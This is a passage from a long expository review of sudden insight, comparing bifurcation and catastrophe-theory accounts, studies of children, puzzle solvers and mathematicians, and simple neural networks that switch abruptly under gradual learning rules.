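rate of change of U = γ(1 − U)² / (0.1² + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U)

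The first term stays close to γ until U is nearly 1, then drops to zero. The second term, fixedness, is largest when U is one half. It is small near 0, where there is little to pull back from, and small again near 1. Small random shifts in U, up or down, represent the mathematician's uncertainty.

Suppose γ is 0.20. The two tendencies cancel out at U = 0.27. If a small disturbance raises U, fixedness brings it back down, and if one lowers U, innovation brings it back up. A state that a system returns to after small disturbances is called an attractor. This attractor is a state of confusion, and a second one, at U = 0.93, is a state of enlightenment. The tendencies also cancel out at U = 0.80, but there the slightest push sends U towards one attractor or the other, like a ball on a ridge between two valleys.

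Solving the equation for higher values of γ shows what happens as innovation gets stronger. The last column gives the time, in the model's own units, for a small disturbance to the confused state to shrink by about 63%.

| γ | Confused attractor | Ridge | Enlightened attractor | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 26 |

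As γ rises, the confused attractor and the ridge move towards each other. Just past 0.26 they meet and disappear, and U climbs rapidly to the enlightened attractor, the only one left. The insight is therefore sudden even though γ rises steadily. The loss of the confused attractor is an example of a bifurcation, in which a small change in a control parameter creates or destroys an attractor or changes its nature.

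The lengthening recovery time is called critical slowing down. Near the bifurcation, innovation and fixedness almost balance over a wide range of U, so the system is pulled back only weakly after a kick. New kicks arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so U varies more. This growing variability is an early warning signal, a measurable change that precedes an abrupt transition. In simulations where γ rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.3, the spread of U grew almost without exception as γ approached the critical value (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean no exceptions).

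Understanding improves gradually even while the model is in its confused state. The confused attractor rises from 0.11 when γ is 0.10 to about 0.50 just before it disappears, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

Tabatabaeian and colleagues did not intend the model as a realistic account of the psychology of insight. They adapted the equation from ecology, where similar equations describe events such as outbreaks of forest insects, because it produces persistent confusion followed by sudden change. The simulated insights are therefore not evidence that real insights have the same cause. The model also doesn't explain what makes γ rise, and it can't show restructuring because nothing in it represents a problem or an idea. It does show which warning signs to expect if insight is a bifurcation.

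### Eight signs of a phase transition

Psychologists had been looking for such signs for decades, mainly in children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in distinct stages, but his critics replied that it improves continuously. To settle such disputes, van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that classifies how smooth changes in conditions can produce sudden jumps. They had introduced the approach in a 1992 paper.

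Their example was conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change the amount. Young children usually say that there is more water in the glass with the higher level. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggested that a child's performance depends on a conflict between mental capacity and misleading appearances. Performance, X, settles where

X³ − aX − b = 0

and a and b depend on those two influences. When a is 3 and b is 0, the equation has three solutions, at about −1.7, 0 and 1.7. The outer two are attractors and the middle one is a ridge. If b slowly increases, a child in the lower state stays there until b reaches 2, when the lower attractor meets the ridge at −1 and X jumps to 2. If b then decreases, the child stays in the upper state until b has fallen to −2.

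Catastrophe theory predicts eight signs, or flags, around a jump of this kind:

| Flag | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Performance changes greatly in a very short time |
| Bimodality | Scores form two separate clusters |
| Inaccessibility | The states in between are unstable, so behaviour doesn't settle there |
| Hysteresis | The switch in one direction comes at a different point from the switch back |
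| Divergence | Two learners who start out almost alike end up far apart |
| Anomalous variance | Behaviour becomes unusually variable around the switch |
| Divergence of linear response | A disturbance causes unusually large swings |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes longer |

The sudden jump and bimodality are the most familiar flags but the weakest evidence, because a process that merely speeds up can also produce a steep rise and two clusters of scores. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore treat them as necessary but not sufficient. They regard the other flags as much better evidence, and recommend finding as many flags as possible in the same behaviour.

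Bimodality, where scores cluster at two levels, is easy to find. Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe! Testing dynamics between competing cognitive states*, analysed the answers of 779 people to four problems about which side of a balance would go down. None of the four were answered correctly by 202 people, 449 got all four right, and only 128 scored in between. A statistical model with two groups fitted the scores far better than one in which success rose smoothly with age. But the scores came from a single test, so the researchers didn't see anyone move from one group to the other. Comparing fully trained language models of different sizes has the same limitation.

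Van der Maas and Molenaar followed individual children, testing 101 of them on conservation in 11 sessions over seven months on a classroom computer. During the study, 31 children used both the correct rule and the rule that a higher level means more water. Of these, 24 improved sharply between one session and the next, within about three weeks. One child switched during a pause of roughly 30 seconds between two parts of a session. Three weeks is long enough for fast but gradual learning, as the researchers acknowledge, so only the 30-second switch is close to a direct observation of a jump.

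Their evidence of unusual variability was mixed. Some children went through a phase of answering "equal" to every problem, even when the amounts differed. Children who were changing rules accounted for 15 of the 27 times this happened, and seven of them did it just before adopting the correct rule. Answering "equal" every time may have come from overgeneralising a discovery. However, children who were only guessing answered repeated questions less consistently than those who were changing rules.

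The researchers looked for hysteresis by rolling a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, then 20, 40 and 80, and back again, asking children each time whether its weight had changed. If how the clay looks conflicts with what a child understands, the child might switch answers at one length as the sausage gets longer and at another as it gets shorter. Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly throughout, and only 11 response patterns showed hysteresis or a single jump. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the results inconclusive.

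Visser and Speekenbrink report a clearer case from one adult who had to judge quickly whether strings of letters were words. The reward shifted gradually back and forth between speed and accuracy. On a scale from 0 (only speed rewarded) to 1 (only accuracy rewarded), this person tended to switch from fast guessing to careful answering at about 0.46, but returned to guessing only at about 0.21. This gap is good evidence of two stable ways of working, though the person already knew both and didn't have to discover either. The same test would be difficult to run on an insight, because people who have seen the solution can't easily go back to not seeing it.

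### Entropy before a discovery about gears

In *The Self-Organization of Insight*, Stephen and Dixon (2008) used the gear puzzle to apply the theory to discoveries that people make for themselves. They argued that an insight is a new structure that organises itself. It arises from interactions between many small parts of the system, with nothing directing the process, much as regular currents form in a heated liquid. Before the change, the connections that hold the old structure together should loosen, which makes behaviour more disordered. Disorder should then fall as the new structure forms.

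The group began by studying hand movements, since many people trace the gears' motion with a finger. According to Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues' summary of the results, the entropy of the finger's movement rose and then fell before preschoolers, older children and adults discovered the "clockwise, anticlockwise" pattern. When the experimenters added randomness to the task, more people discovered the pattern, and they did so sooner.

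Entropy in these studies measures how varied the repetitions in a movement are. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Record the movement many times a second, and describe the state at each moment by the current measurement together with a few earlier ones.
2. Find all pairs of moments at which the state was nearly the same.
3. Look for runs of such matches, in which the movement retraces an earlier stretch for a while.
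4. Work out what share of the runs has each length, and combine the shares:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that are i moments long. The entropy is 0 if there are two runs that both last four moments, and 1.58 bits if there are three runs, all of different lengths.

Calling this quantity disorder can be misleading. Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues calculated it for three kinds of artificial signal, and the completely random one had the lowest entropy. A random signal rarely retraces its path for more than a moment, so nearly all its runs are short. A peak in entropy before a discovery therefore shows that the pattern of movement became more varied, but not necessarily more random.

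In a later experiment, the group tracked eye movements to see whether entropy also predicted the next discovery, a parity rule based on counting the gears. Thirty-three undergraduates solved 32 puzzles in a computer game. They explained their thinking aloud, so the experimenters could tell when someone first used the rule. Twenty-two of them discovered it, at a median of trial 20.

Before the discovery, participants were already getting 84% of the puzzles right, and their accuracy wasn't improving with practice. Entropy predicted who was about to find the rule. It rose and fell more steeply over the six puzzles before a discovery than over the six before any other puzzle. The entropy measurements came from before participants first used the rule, so counting the gears can't have caused the pattern. Response times didn't predict who was about to find the rule, and neither did the number or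 length of participants' pauses on one spot.

The effect was modest. If entropy were unrelated to discovery, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. Average entropy moved by no more than a few tenths of a bit, while the standard deviation across single trials was 0.80 bits. The result was stronger for a second measure, which describes how the strength of the eye's fluctuations is divided between slow and fast ones. This measure rose and fell over the session in people who found the rule but not in those who didn't. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

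The experiment with added randomness is particularly valuable because the researchers intervened instead of only observing. Their result fits a system with two attractors, since stronger kicks push such a system over the ridge sooner. But stronger kicks have this effect whether or not the old state is losing its stability. In Tabatabaeian and colleagues' model, extra noise would hasten the insight at γ = 0.20, far from the bifurcation, as well as at 0.25. A simpler explanation is that a disturbance makes tracing the gears more laborious and gives people a reason to look for a shortcut.

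Nobody gets stuck on the gear puzzle, so Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues repeated the analysis with the eight-coin problem, where people do. They measured the width of children's pupils, which varies with mental effort and surprise as well as with light. Before the solution, the pupil widths of children who solved the problem had higher entropy and fluctuated less predictably than those of children who didn't. The average width and its ordinary variability didn't show this difference, and neither did a measure of slow and fast fluctuations like the second one in the gear study.

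This extends the finding to a puzzle with a real impasse, but it compares two groups of children. The solvers' pupils may have behaved differently from the start, perhaps because they were trying harder or exploring more. A warning sign would have to appear within an individual child as that child neared the solution.

### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Tabatabaeian and colleagues made that comparison within individuals. They filmed three women and three men, all mathematicians with PhD-level training, working alone at boards in their own departments. Each tried to prove two statements from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, one about sets and one about geometry. Putnam problems are hard even for people who like mathematics, and in most years the median score is 0 or 1 out of 120.

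The 12 sessions lasted just over four hours in total and contained 24 insights, moments when someone exclaimed "aha" or "ohhhhhh, I see". Including a pilot with a seventh mathematician, which brings the totals to 14 sessions and 27 insights, didn't change the results. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis watched the videos and noted each time a mathematician's attention moved from one thing on the board to another, judging by gaze, speech, gestures, writing and erasing. There were 4,653 of these shifts, or roughly one every three or four seconds.

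The study measured the surprisal of each shift:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the shift, given the previous 60 seconds)

A shift that is certain given the recent pattern has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with a probability of a half has 1 bit, and one with a probability of an eighth has 3 bits. For example, one mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers, and usually looked from it to a nearby list, a move with an average surprisal of 1.2 bits. Halfway through the session, she looked from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board, a move with a surprisal of 3.16 bits. About 30 seconds later, she had an insight.

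The simulated mathematicians produced comparable data. Each had 25 items on the board and two random sets of habits for moving between them, one for complete confusion and one for full understanding. At any moment, the model blended the two sets in proportion to U. The average surprisals, in bits, were:

| | Away from an insight | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mathematicians | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
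| Simulated mathematicians | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the real sessions, surprisal began to rise gradually more than two minutes before the insight, peaked shortly after the exclamation, and then fell steeply. It didn't rise over a session as a whole, so filling boards and tiredness don't explain the result. The researchers also made 500 shuffled versions of the data, changing the order in which each mathematician attended to items but keeping the timing of the shifts and the number of visits to each item. The increase before an insight was larger than in nearly all the shuffled versions (p = 0.03), and so was the increase afterwards (p < 0.01).

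These differences are small, since a surprisal of 1.07 bits corresponds to a probability of about 48%, and 1.23 bits to about 43%. Single shifts vary much more than that, so a computer monitoring one mathematician would probably raise many false alarms. In *Scientific American*'s *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings*, Tabatabaeian imagines software that detects when a user is close to a breakthrough and avoids interrupting. That would require reliable predictions for individuals, which an average over 24 insights from six people is far from providing.

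The timing depends on when people speak. A mathematician may have an idea, check it silently for a minute and only then say "aha", so some of the unusual shifts before the exclamation would be consequences of the insight. Work on a proof has no running score that could date the insight instead, but other experimenters avoid this problem by choosing a task in which insight shows up in performance. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* used a task like Löwe and colleagues' coloured dots and dated each insight by a sudden rise in accuracy on the hardest trials.

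The dating matters more because surprisal compares each shift with the previous minute. Any change in habits raises it, and it falls again once the new habits fill the 60-second window. The steep fall after an insight is therefore weak evidence that the mathematician's thinking had settled into a new stable state. The same applies to the rise beforehand if the change of habits came before the exclamation. Averaging over a sliding window and over many insights can also make an abrupt change look gradual. Tabatabaeian and colleagues found similar results with windows a third shorter and a third longer, so the results do not depend on using exactly 60 seconds, but every version of the measure would rise and fall after a change in habits.

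The gear studies and the blackboard study also differ in when the signal peaks. Entropy in the gear puzzle peaked and began to fall before people used the parity rule, while the mathematicians' surprisal peaked after they spoke. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different measures and dated discoveries differently. But a theory that predicted a warning sign of a definite shape should eventually specify when the peak occurs relative to the discovery.

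The study's most direct evidence of restructuring is that, around an insight, mathematicians stopped moving between items that had often gone together and began linking items they had never linked before. This resembles how the mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own insights, as recognising a kinship between facts long known but wrongly thought unrelated. We would expect someone who had just formed a new representation to shift their attention in this way, though the shift is not itself a new representation.

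### Losing stability or exploring more

Unpredictable behaviour before an insight can have more ordinary causes. After a long impasse, people may get frustrated and try anything. They may also decide to look for new connections, as advice books on mathematical problem solving recommend. Or a chance glance at two related things on the board may help them make the connection. *Scientific American* likewise leaves open whether a half-formed idea led the mathematicians to connect things across the board or frustrated searching led them to the idea. Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician who wasn't involved in the study, told the magazine he would like to see the method combined with in-depth interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking.

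Frustration may be compatible with the bifurcation account. Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest that it could make people less attached to their first idea and more open to others, which would mean a higher γ in their model. Frustration would then cause the instability. It would be a rival explanation only if it made people search more widely without making their understanding of the problem less stable.

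A standard formula shows why variability alone can't distinguish these two cases. Near an attractor, if random kicks have strength σ and the system returns at rate α, then

variance = σ² / 2α

The variance rises if the return rate falls, which is critical slowing down, or if the kicks get stronger, which is a reasonable description of wider exploration. In Tabatabaeian and colleagues' model, the return rate falls from 0.47 to 0.19 when γ goes from 0.20 to 0.25, so the variance becomes about two and a half times as large. Kicks that were 57% stronger would increase the variance by the same factor without any loss of stability.

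Recovery time does distinguish falling stability from stronger kicks. The correlation between the system's deviation from the attractor at one moment and its deviation a time t later is e^(−αt). For deviations one unit of time apart, the correlation rises from 0.62 to 0.83 in the example where stability falls, and stays at 0.62 in the example where the kicks get stronger. Surprisal measures only how unexpected a shift is, not how long a disturbance lasts, so we can't tell from the blackboard study which of the two happened.

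Researchers in other fields have found that variability can rise without critical slowing down. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* treated the absence of slowing down before market crashes as evidence that they are not critical transitions, but allowed that rising variability could still be a sign of danger. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) developed a way to estimate the strength of the noise separately from the overall variability, which helps researchers recognise transitions caused by a change in the noise. However, the estimates become very uncertain close to the transition, where they matter most. Researchers looking for precursors in a neural network can at least measure its internal state directly, which they cannot do with a mathematician.

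Another weakness in the model's support for the measure is that surprisal in the simulations could rise even without random kicks. As the confused attractor moves from 0.11 to 0.50, the simulated mathematician goes from following mostly one set of habits to following an even blend of two, which is generally less predictable. Tabatabaeian and colleagues show that, under fairly general assumptions, more variable understanding often leads to less predictable behaviour. But inferring unstable understanding from unpredictable behaviour is less secure, because a steady drift in understanding could have the same effect.

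The reliability of early warning signals is also in doubt elsewhere in psychology. Clinicians hoped that growing instability in a patient's daily emotions would signal the start or end of a period of illness. In *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) question whether these signals can predict changes in symptoms. The absence of signals does not rule out a transition either, since *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes model ecosystems that collapse abruptly without the usual signs. Some abrupt changes involve no bifurcation, because a gradual learning rule can produce them by itself.

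A more direct test would disturb people and see how they recover. Piaget's interviews included a similar technique called countersuggestion, in which the interviewer argues for the opposite of the child's answer. Van der Maas and Molenaar interpret this as a push towards the other state. A child with only one stable way of seeing the problem should resist it, while a child in transition might switch and stay switched, although some children may give in only to be polite. An experimenter could interrupt a mathematician at random moments with an unrelated question and record how long the earlier pattern of work takes to return. If confusion loses its stability before an insight, this recovery should get slower as the insight approaches. If the mathematician is only searching more widely, the recovery time should stay about the same.

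## Sudden switches from a gradual learning rule

In the bifurcation account, an insight is sudden because conditions change until the old way of seeing a problem becomes unstable. But a learner can also switch abruptly while conditions stay the same and it keeps making small adjustments according to a single rule. If people's insights arise this way, insight requires no special mental process.

Many psychologists have thought that insight needs a mechanism separate from gradual learning. According to Löwe and colleagues, this is partly because people often can't retrace the steps that led to an insight, and because brain studies have linked insights to different regions from gradual learning. Earlier computer models of insight included extra mechanisms to produce it. One keeps several strategies available and switches between them. Another has separate modules for explicit and implicit knowledge,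 and reaches an insight when an internal measure of confidence passes a threshold.

### Two weights multiplied together

The smallest example of a sudden switch from a gradual rule is a network with two adjustable numbers, or weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so only the product ab affects the output. Suppose the product should equal s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that gradient descent then changes the weights as follows:

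τ × (rate of change of a) = b(s − ab)

τ × (rate of change of b) = a(s − ab)

The constant τ (tau) sets the unit of time, and is larger if the program takes smaller steps. As with the three multiplied numbers in Singh and colleagues' example, small weights hold each other back. If a and b are equal, their product u follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

Growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u₁ is

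t = (τ/2s) × ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

When s is 1 and the product starts at 0.001, it reaches the half-way point after about 3.5τ. Starting from 0.000001, it takes about 6.9τ. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ in both cases. A network with only one weight has no such wait:

| Time, in units of τ | One weight | Two weights, product starting at 0.001 | Two weights, product starting at 0.000001 |
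|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.007 | 0.000007 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A smaller starting value lengthens the wait before the rise but doesn't make the rise faster. The curve looks sharper only because the rise is a smaller share of the training run, and that share can be made arbitrarily small. The one-weight network can learn exactly the same relationship between input and output. The plateau therefore comes from the path that learning takes, since neither the task nor the final solution requires a plateau.

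If both weights were exactly zero, they would stay there, but any small positive product grows. During the wait, u doubles about every 0.35τ, although this growth isn't visible on an ordinary graph (larger networks can also make hidden progress). In Tabatabaeian and colleagues' model, by contrast, as long as the confused state exists, it pulls the learner back after a small disturbance. Here nothing holds the two weights near zero, and a small push upwards brings the jump closer, so there is no recovery time that could lengthen as a warning sign.

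Two networks with identical outputs can take very different times to jump, because the wait also depends on how the product is split between the weights. For example, weights of 1 and 0.001 have the same product as two weights of about 0.03, so they give the same outputs. But the network with unequal weights reaches the half-way point after about 0.6τ instead of 3.5τ, because its large weight makes the small one grow quickly from the start.

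### One jump after another

Most tasks contain several regularities of different strengths. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the same equation to a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The difference between animals and plants is the strongest regularity, while the differences between bird and fish and between tree and flower are weaker. Each regularity has its own value of s. With a starting product of 0.001, halving s from 1 to 0.5 moves the half-way point from about 3.5τ to 6.2τ.

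The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants in one fast transition, and makes the finer distinctions later. As it learns each distinction, the items move apart along it in the network's internal representation, and its answers change too. For a while it wrongly predicts that salmon can fly, because it has grouped salmon with canaries as animals but has not yet separated fish from birds. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the distinctions at about the same time and never makes this kind of temporary error.

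Saxe and colleagues compare these stages with children's development. Children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, can go through long periods of little change followed by abrupt reorganisation, and sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. The comparison is qualitative, since the researchers did not fit the equations to the progress of individual children. Their account still offers an alternative to van der Maas and Molenaar's view that a jump in development comes from the loss of a stable state.

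The exact solutions assume small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs and a linear network, which only multiplies and adds. On one task, Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

### The same task for people and networks

Löwe and colleagues tested whether such a simple process could reproduce the behaviour of people who have an insight. They gave their coloured-dot task to 99 small networks, each paired with one of their 99 human participants. They adjusted the strength of each network's motion signal so that, before colour became useful, the network was about as accurate as its paired participant.

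The networks practised on 600 easy trials and then did 200 trials at all noise levels. Colour was random throughout these 800 trials and became useful afterwards. For the people, it became useful after 400 trials.

The researchers applied their steepness test to the networks as well, using the same S-shaped curve for accuracy on the noisiest trials:

accuracy = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−m(t − t_s)))

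The curve rises from y_min to y_max and is steepest at the switch point, t_s, where its slope is m(y_max − y_min)/4. The researchers corrected this slope for how well the curve fitted, then compared it with the steepest slope in the control group, using a separate control group for the networks.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched suddenly | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
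| Standard deviation of the delay | 95 trials | 105 trials |
| Accuracy on the noisiest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the noisiest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

The test was slightly easier for people to pass because their control group had 20 members, while the networks' had 99. By chance alone, about one person in 21 would have a steeper curve than all 20 controls, or about five of the 99 people tested. For the networks, chance would produce about one. Both numbers are far too small to explain the results.

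In both groups, the delays were spread over about 300 trials, with no reliable sign of clustering around a typical value. The networks therefore showed all three behavioural signs of insight, including variable delays and a switch that only some networks made.

### How colour stays unused until a gate opens

Each network receives two numbers, x_m for motion and x_c for colour. Their signs show which answer each feature favours. The network multiplies each number by a weight, w, and by a second adjustable number, g, called a gate:

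output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

The sign of the output determines which key the network chooses. The weight and gate for colour are two multiplied numbers like a and b, and the whole network is equivalent to a simple two-layer linear network. All four weights and gates start at 0.01. Training reduces

½(output − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

where y is 1 or −1, depending on the correct answer. The second term penalises large gates. A penalty of this kind, proportional to the absolute size of a number, is known as L1 regularisation. After each trial, colour's weight and gate change as Löwe and colleagues set out:

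change in w_c = −α x_c g_c (output − y) + noise

change in g_c = −α x_c w_c (output − y) − αλ sign(g_c) + noise

The same equations hold for motion. The learning rate α is 0.6, the penalty strength λ is 0.07, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. All three stay fixed, so the same rule operates before, during and after a switch.

While colour is random, the penalty keeps the colour gate near zero, so errors hardly correct the colour weight. The weight has no penalty of its own either, so it drifts with the noise. Eight hundred random steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically carry it about 1.4 from its starting point. The drift doesn't affect the network's answers, because even a large weight multiplied by a gate near zero gives almost nothing.

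Once colour is useful, every error pushes the colour gate open with a force proportional to the colour weight. A rough calculation shows why some gates open and others don't. Suppose the average size of the colour input is 0.22 and motion already supplies half of the correct output, leaving an error of 0.5. The push on the gate is then 0.22 × 0.5 × w_c, or 0.11 × w_c, and the penalty pushes back with a force of 0.07. The gate opens if the weight's magnitude exceeds about 0.64. As it opens, the weight starts to grow too, and each makes the other grow faster. This calculation ignores noise, which can carry a network past the threshold later and so helps to explain why the delays vary.

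The average sizes that Löwe and colleagues measured fit this explanation:

| | Networks that switched | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Colour weight when colour became useful | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour gate when colour became useful | about 0 | about 0 |
| Colour gate at the switch point | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Colour gate at the end | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Motion gate at the end | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The networks that later switched had also been slightly worse on the noisiest trials before colour became useful, scoring 58% against 64% for the others. This makes sense if a larger remaining error produces larger updates to the colour gate. The people who later switched had scored 59%, against 62% for the rest, but the researchers treated this as no difference because it could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

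Interventions also support the explanation. At the moment colour became useful, Löwe and colleagues set the weights in 99 new networks to the average sizes in networks that had switched, and left the gates unchanged. The share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No network switched when they removed the noise from learning. Adding noise to only the colour weight and gate was enough to produce switches, but adding it to only the motion weight and gate wasn't. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later.

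Löwe and colleagues call what the closed gate conceals "silent knowledge". The phrase fits the period after colour becomes useful, when within five trials errors were pushing the future switchers' colour gates much harder than before, although their behaviour had not yet changed. It fits the earlier period less well, because colour predicted nothing then, so a large colour weight can't have contained any knowledge of the rule. The weight was large mostly by chance, and it made the network ready to learn the rule.

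### How far the match goes

The similar numbers of people (49) and networks (46) that switched are limited evidence for the model. By changing the amount of noise, the researchers could make none or all of the networks switch, and they describe their choice of penalty strength as arbitrary. A more informative result is that sudden, delayed and selective switches can all occur in one simple network. The model also doesn't predict which people will switch, since networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be paired with people who switched.

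The pattern depends on the type of penalty. L2 regularisation penalises the square of each gate, so the penalty's force weakens as the gate closes. With the same λ, the force on a gate of 0.01 is 0.0007, a hundred times weaker than under L1, so even a small push from errors can open the gate. Networks with an L2 penalty did improve abruptly, but they lacked the wide range of delays, and switching was not limited to a subset of them. Networks without any penalty also failed to reproduce the human pattern. Both kinds did better at the task than the L1 networks, whose human-like delay meant that, as a group, they started using colour later. Löwe and colleagues leave open what kind of task would make an L1 penalty useful.

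They also trained larger networks with a hidden layer of 48 units between the input and the output. With an L1 penalty, 18.2% of them switched abruptly after a delay. The mechanism therefore isn't confined to the smallest network, but it was much less common in the larger ones, at least with the settings the researchers used. Even 48 units are very few compared with a language model, and the researchers say they don't know how well the result scales.

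The steepness test is an imperfect measure of insight in people, since only 39 of the 49 it picked out (79.6%) reported using colour. The test and the questionnaire agreed about 71 of all 99 participants, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Networks can't fill in a questionnaire, so steepness is the only evidence that they had anything like an insight. They may have more in common with the ten people who switched suddenly but didn't report using colour than with the 39 who did.

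Unlike the participants in most research on insight, these people had no stated problem to solve and weren't stuck. The researchers had excluded 96 others for doing too poorly on the easier motion trials, although earlier studies without this rule found similar switches. Löwe and colleagues still regard the delay before the switch as analogous to an impasse, because people are blind to the better strategy until it ends.

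Two further experiments tested whether the switches were spontaneous. In one, with 61 people, the noisiest dots moved completely at random, and participants received instructions instead of feedback on each answer. In the other, 29 people saw no very noisy trials until the sixth block of 100. Many people switched suddenly in both, so neither feedback nor long experience of very noisy trials seems necessary. The result without feedback is hard to reconcile with the model, which learns only by comparing its output with the correct answer. To learn that way, people in that experiment would have needed something else to compare their answers with, such as their own judgement of the motion on easier trials.

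### A jump near a ghost

Multiplied weights are not the only route from small steps to a sudden improvement. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied recurrent networks, which process information over time by feeding their own activity back into themselves. Their simplest model has one changing quantity, κ (kappa), and one number to learn, r:

rate of change of κ = r + κ²

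The task is to output 0 until time T and then 1 until 2T. Each attempt starts with κ at zero, and the output switches to 1 when κ becomes very large.

If r is negative, κ settles at a resting point and the output never switches. As r rises to zero, two resting points meet and vanish, which is a bifurcation. Just above zero there is nowhere left to rest, but κ still moves extremely slowly past the place where the resting points were. Mathematicians call this bottleneck a ghost. The output switches after a time of

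π / (2√r)

and the network can use the bottleneck as a timer. To wait for 100 units of time, for example, it needs r to be about 0.00025.

Dinc and colleagues started r at ten times the right value and trained it by gradient descent. At first the output switched at time 32, 68 units too early. The loss is the size of this error. Far from the ghost, changing r has little effect on the timing, so the steps are tiny. As r approaches the right value, the gradient grows to about 32 times its initial size. In their run, the loss fell abruptly after about 1,500 steps. The equation implies that the first 90% of training reduces the loss only from 68 to 50, while the last 1.5%, or about 23 steps, removes the final 29 units.

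During this jump, r stays positive, so the network crosses no bifurcation. The loss also measures the error in time continuously, so the sudden fall did not come from a pass mark.

If the learning rate is too high, training can fail altogether. A large step can carry r below a quarter of its ideal value, where the output doesn't switch on before the attempt ends. A slightly different r then gives exactly the same wrong output, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region the no-learning zone. The highest learning rate that avoids it is

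(3π⁴/32) × T⁻⁵

which means that doubling the delay requires steps 32 times smaller. A network in this zone is stuck in a stronger sense than one on a plateau, because it gets no information about which way to go. This makes it a closer parallel to an impasse, except that the simple model never gets out. In larger networks, the researchers found that making the output less confident, so that it was no longer almost exactly 0 or 1, allowed learning to resume.

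They also looked for ghosts in networks of 100 artificial neurons. One network had connections restricted so that a single number could describe its activity. It learned the timing task suddenly, with a ghost but no bifurcation, as the simple model predicts. A less restricted network had to remember which of two signals it had seen and respond after a delay. Its loss dropped sharply twice. The first drop came with a bifurcation that created two attractors, one for each response, but the network still responded too early. The second came with two ghosts, which delayed the response. In a network with no restrictions on its connections, the sharp drop in loss again coincided with new resting points, and a ghost appeared later.

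A sudden fall in the loss is poor evidence for or against a bifurcation, because jumps with and without one can occur in the same training run. Dinc and colleagues showed that the ghost mechanism can also produce a plateau followed by a jump, but they did not compare their networks with people, so the mechanism hasn't been tested as an explanation of human insight.

### What a matching curve can establish

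Löwe and colleagues' networks are a counterexample to the claim that sudden, delayed and selective improvement requires a process separate from ordinary learning. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, however simple the network. Showing that human insight works the same way would take much more evidence, because a person who wondered whether the colours meant anything, and tested the idea over the next few trials, would produce the same late, steep learning curve without noisy weights or gates.

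It is harder to say whether the networks restructure anything. Löwe and colleagues say their model lacks complex mechanisms such as restructuring, but they also say they want to show how fast restructuring of representations can occur in simple networks. A network that switches comes to rely more on colour than on motion. But it received the two as separate numbers from the start, so it never had to find a new way of describing the dots.

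A closed gate captures one feature of the eight-coin problem that the argument about component skills leaves out. The colour signal reaches the network throughout but has almost no influence until the gate opens, much as people know how to stack coins but don't think of doing it. However, every trial gives the network some evidence in favour of colour, while someone sliding coins around on a table gets none in favour of stacking.

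The networks also don't reproduce the "Aha!" feeling. Löwe and colleagues say that present-day machines can't have such moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking. In people, the researchers suggest, a sudden change in behaviour during gradual learning might itself cause the feeling. If so, people should begin to use colour before they notice doing so, whereas someone who discovers the rule by reasoning should notice it before using it. The questionnaire was given too late to show which came first. Experimenters could ask people at intervals during the task what they had noticed, although the questions might draw attention to the colours.

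## Whether a jump across model sizes happens in any one learner

Löwe and colleagues could follow each person and each network from one trial to the next and see when each one switched. Nobody can do that with a graph of performance against model size, because every point is a separate model. Wei and colleagues describe their curves as plotting "the performance of different models". OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters separately, and the smaller one is still bad at three-digit addition.

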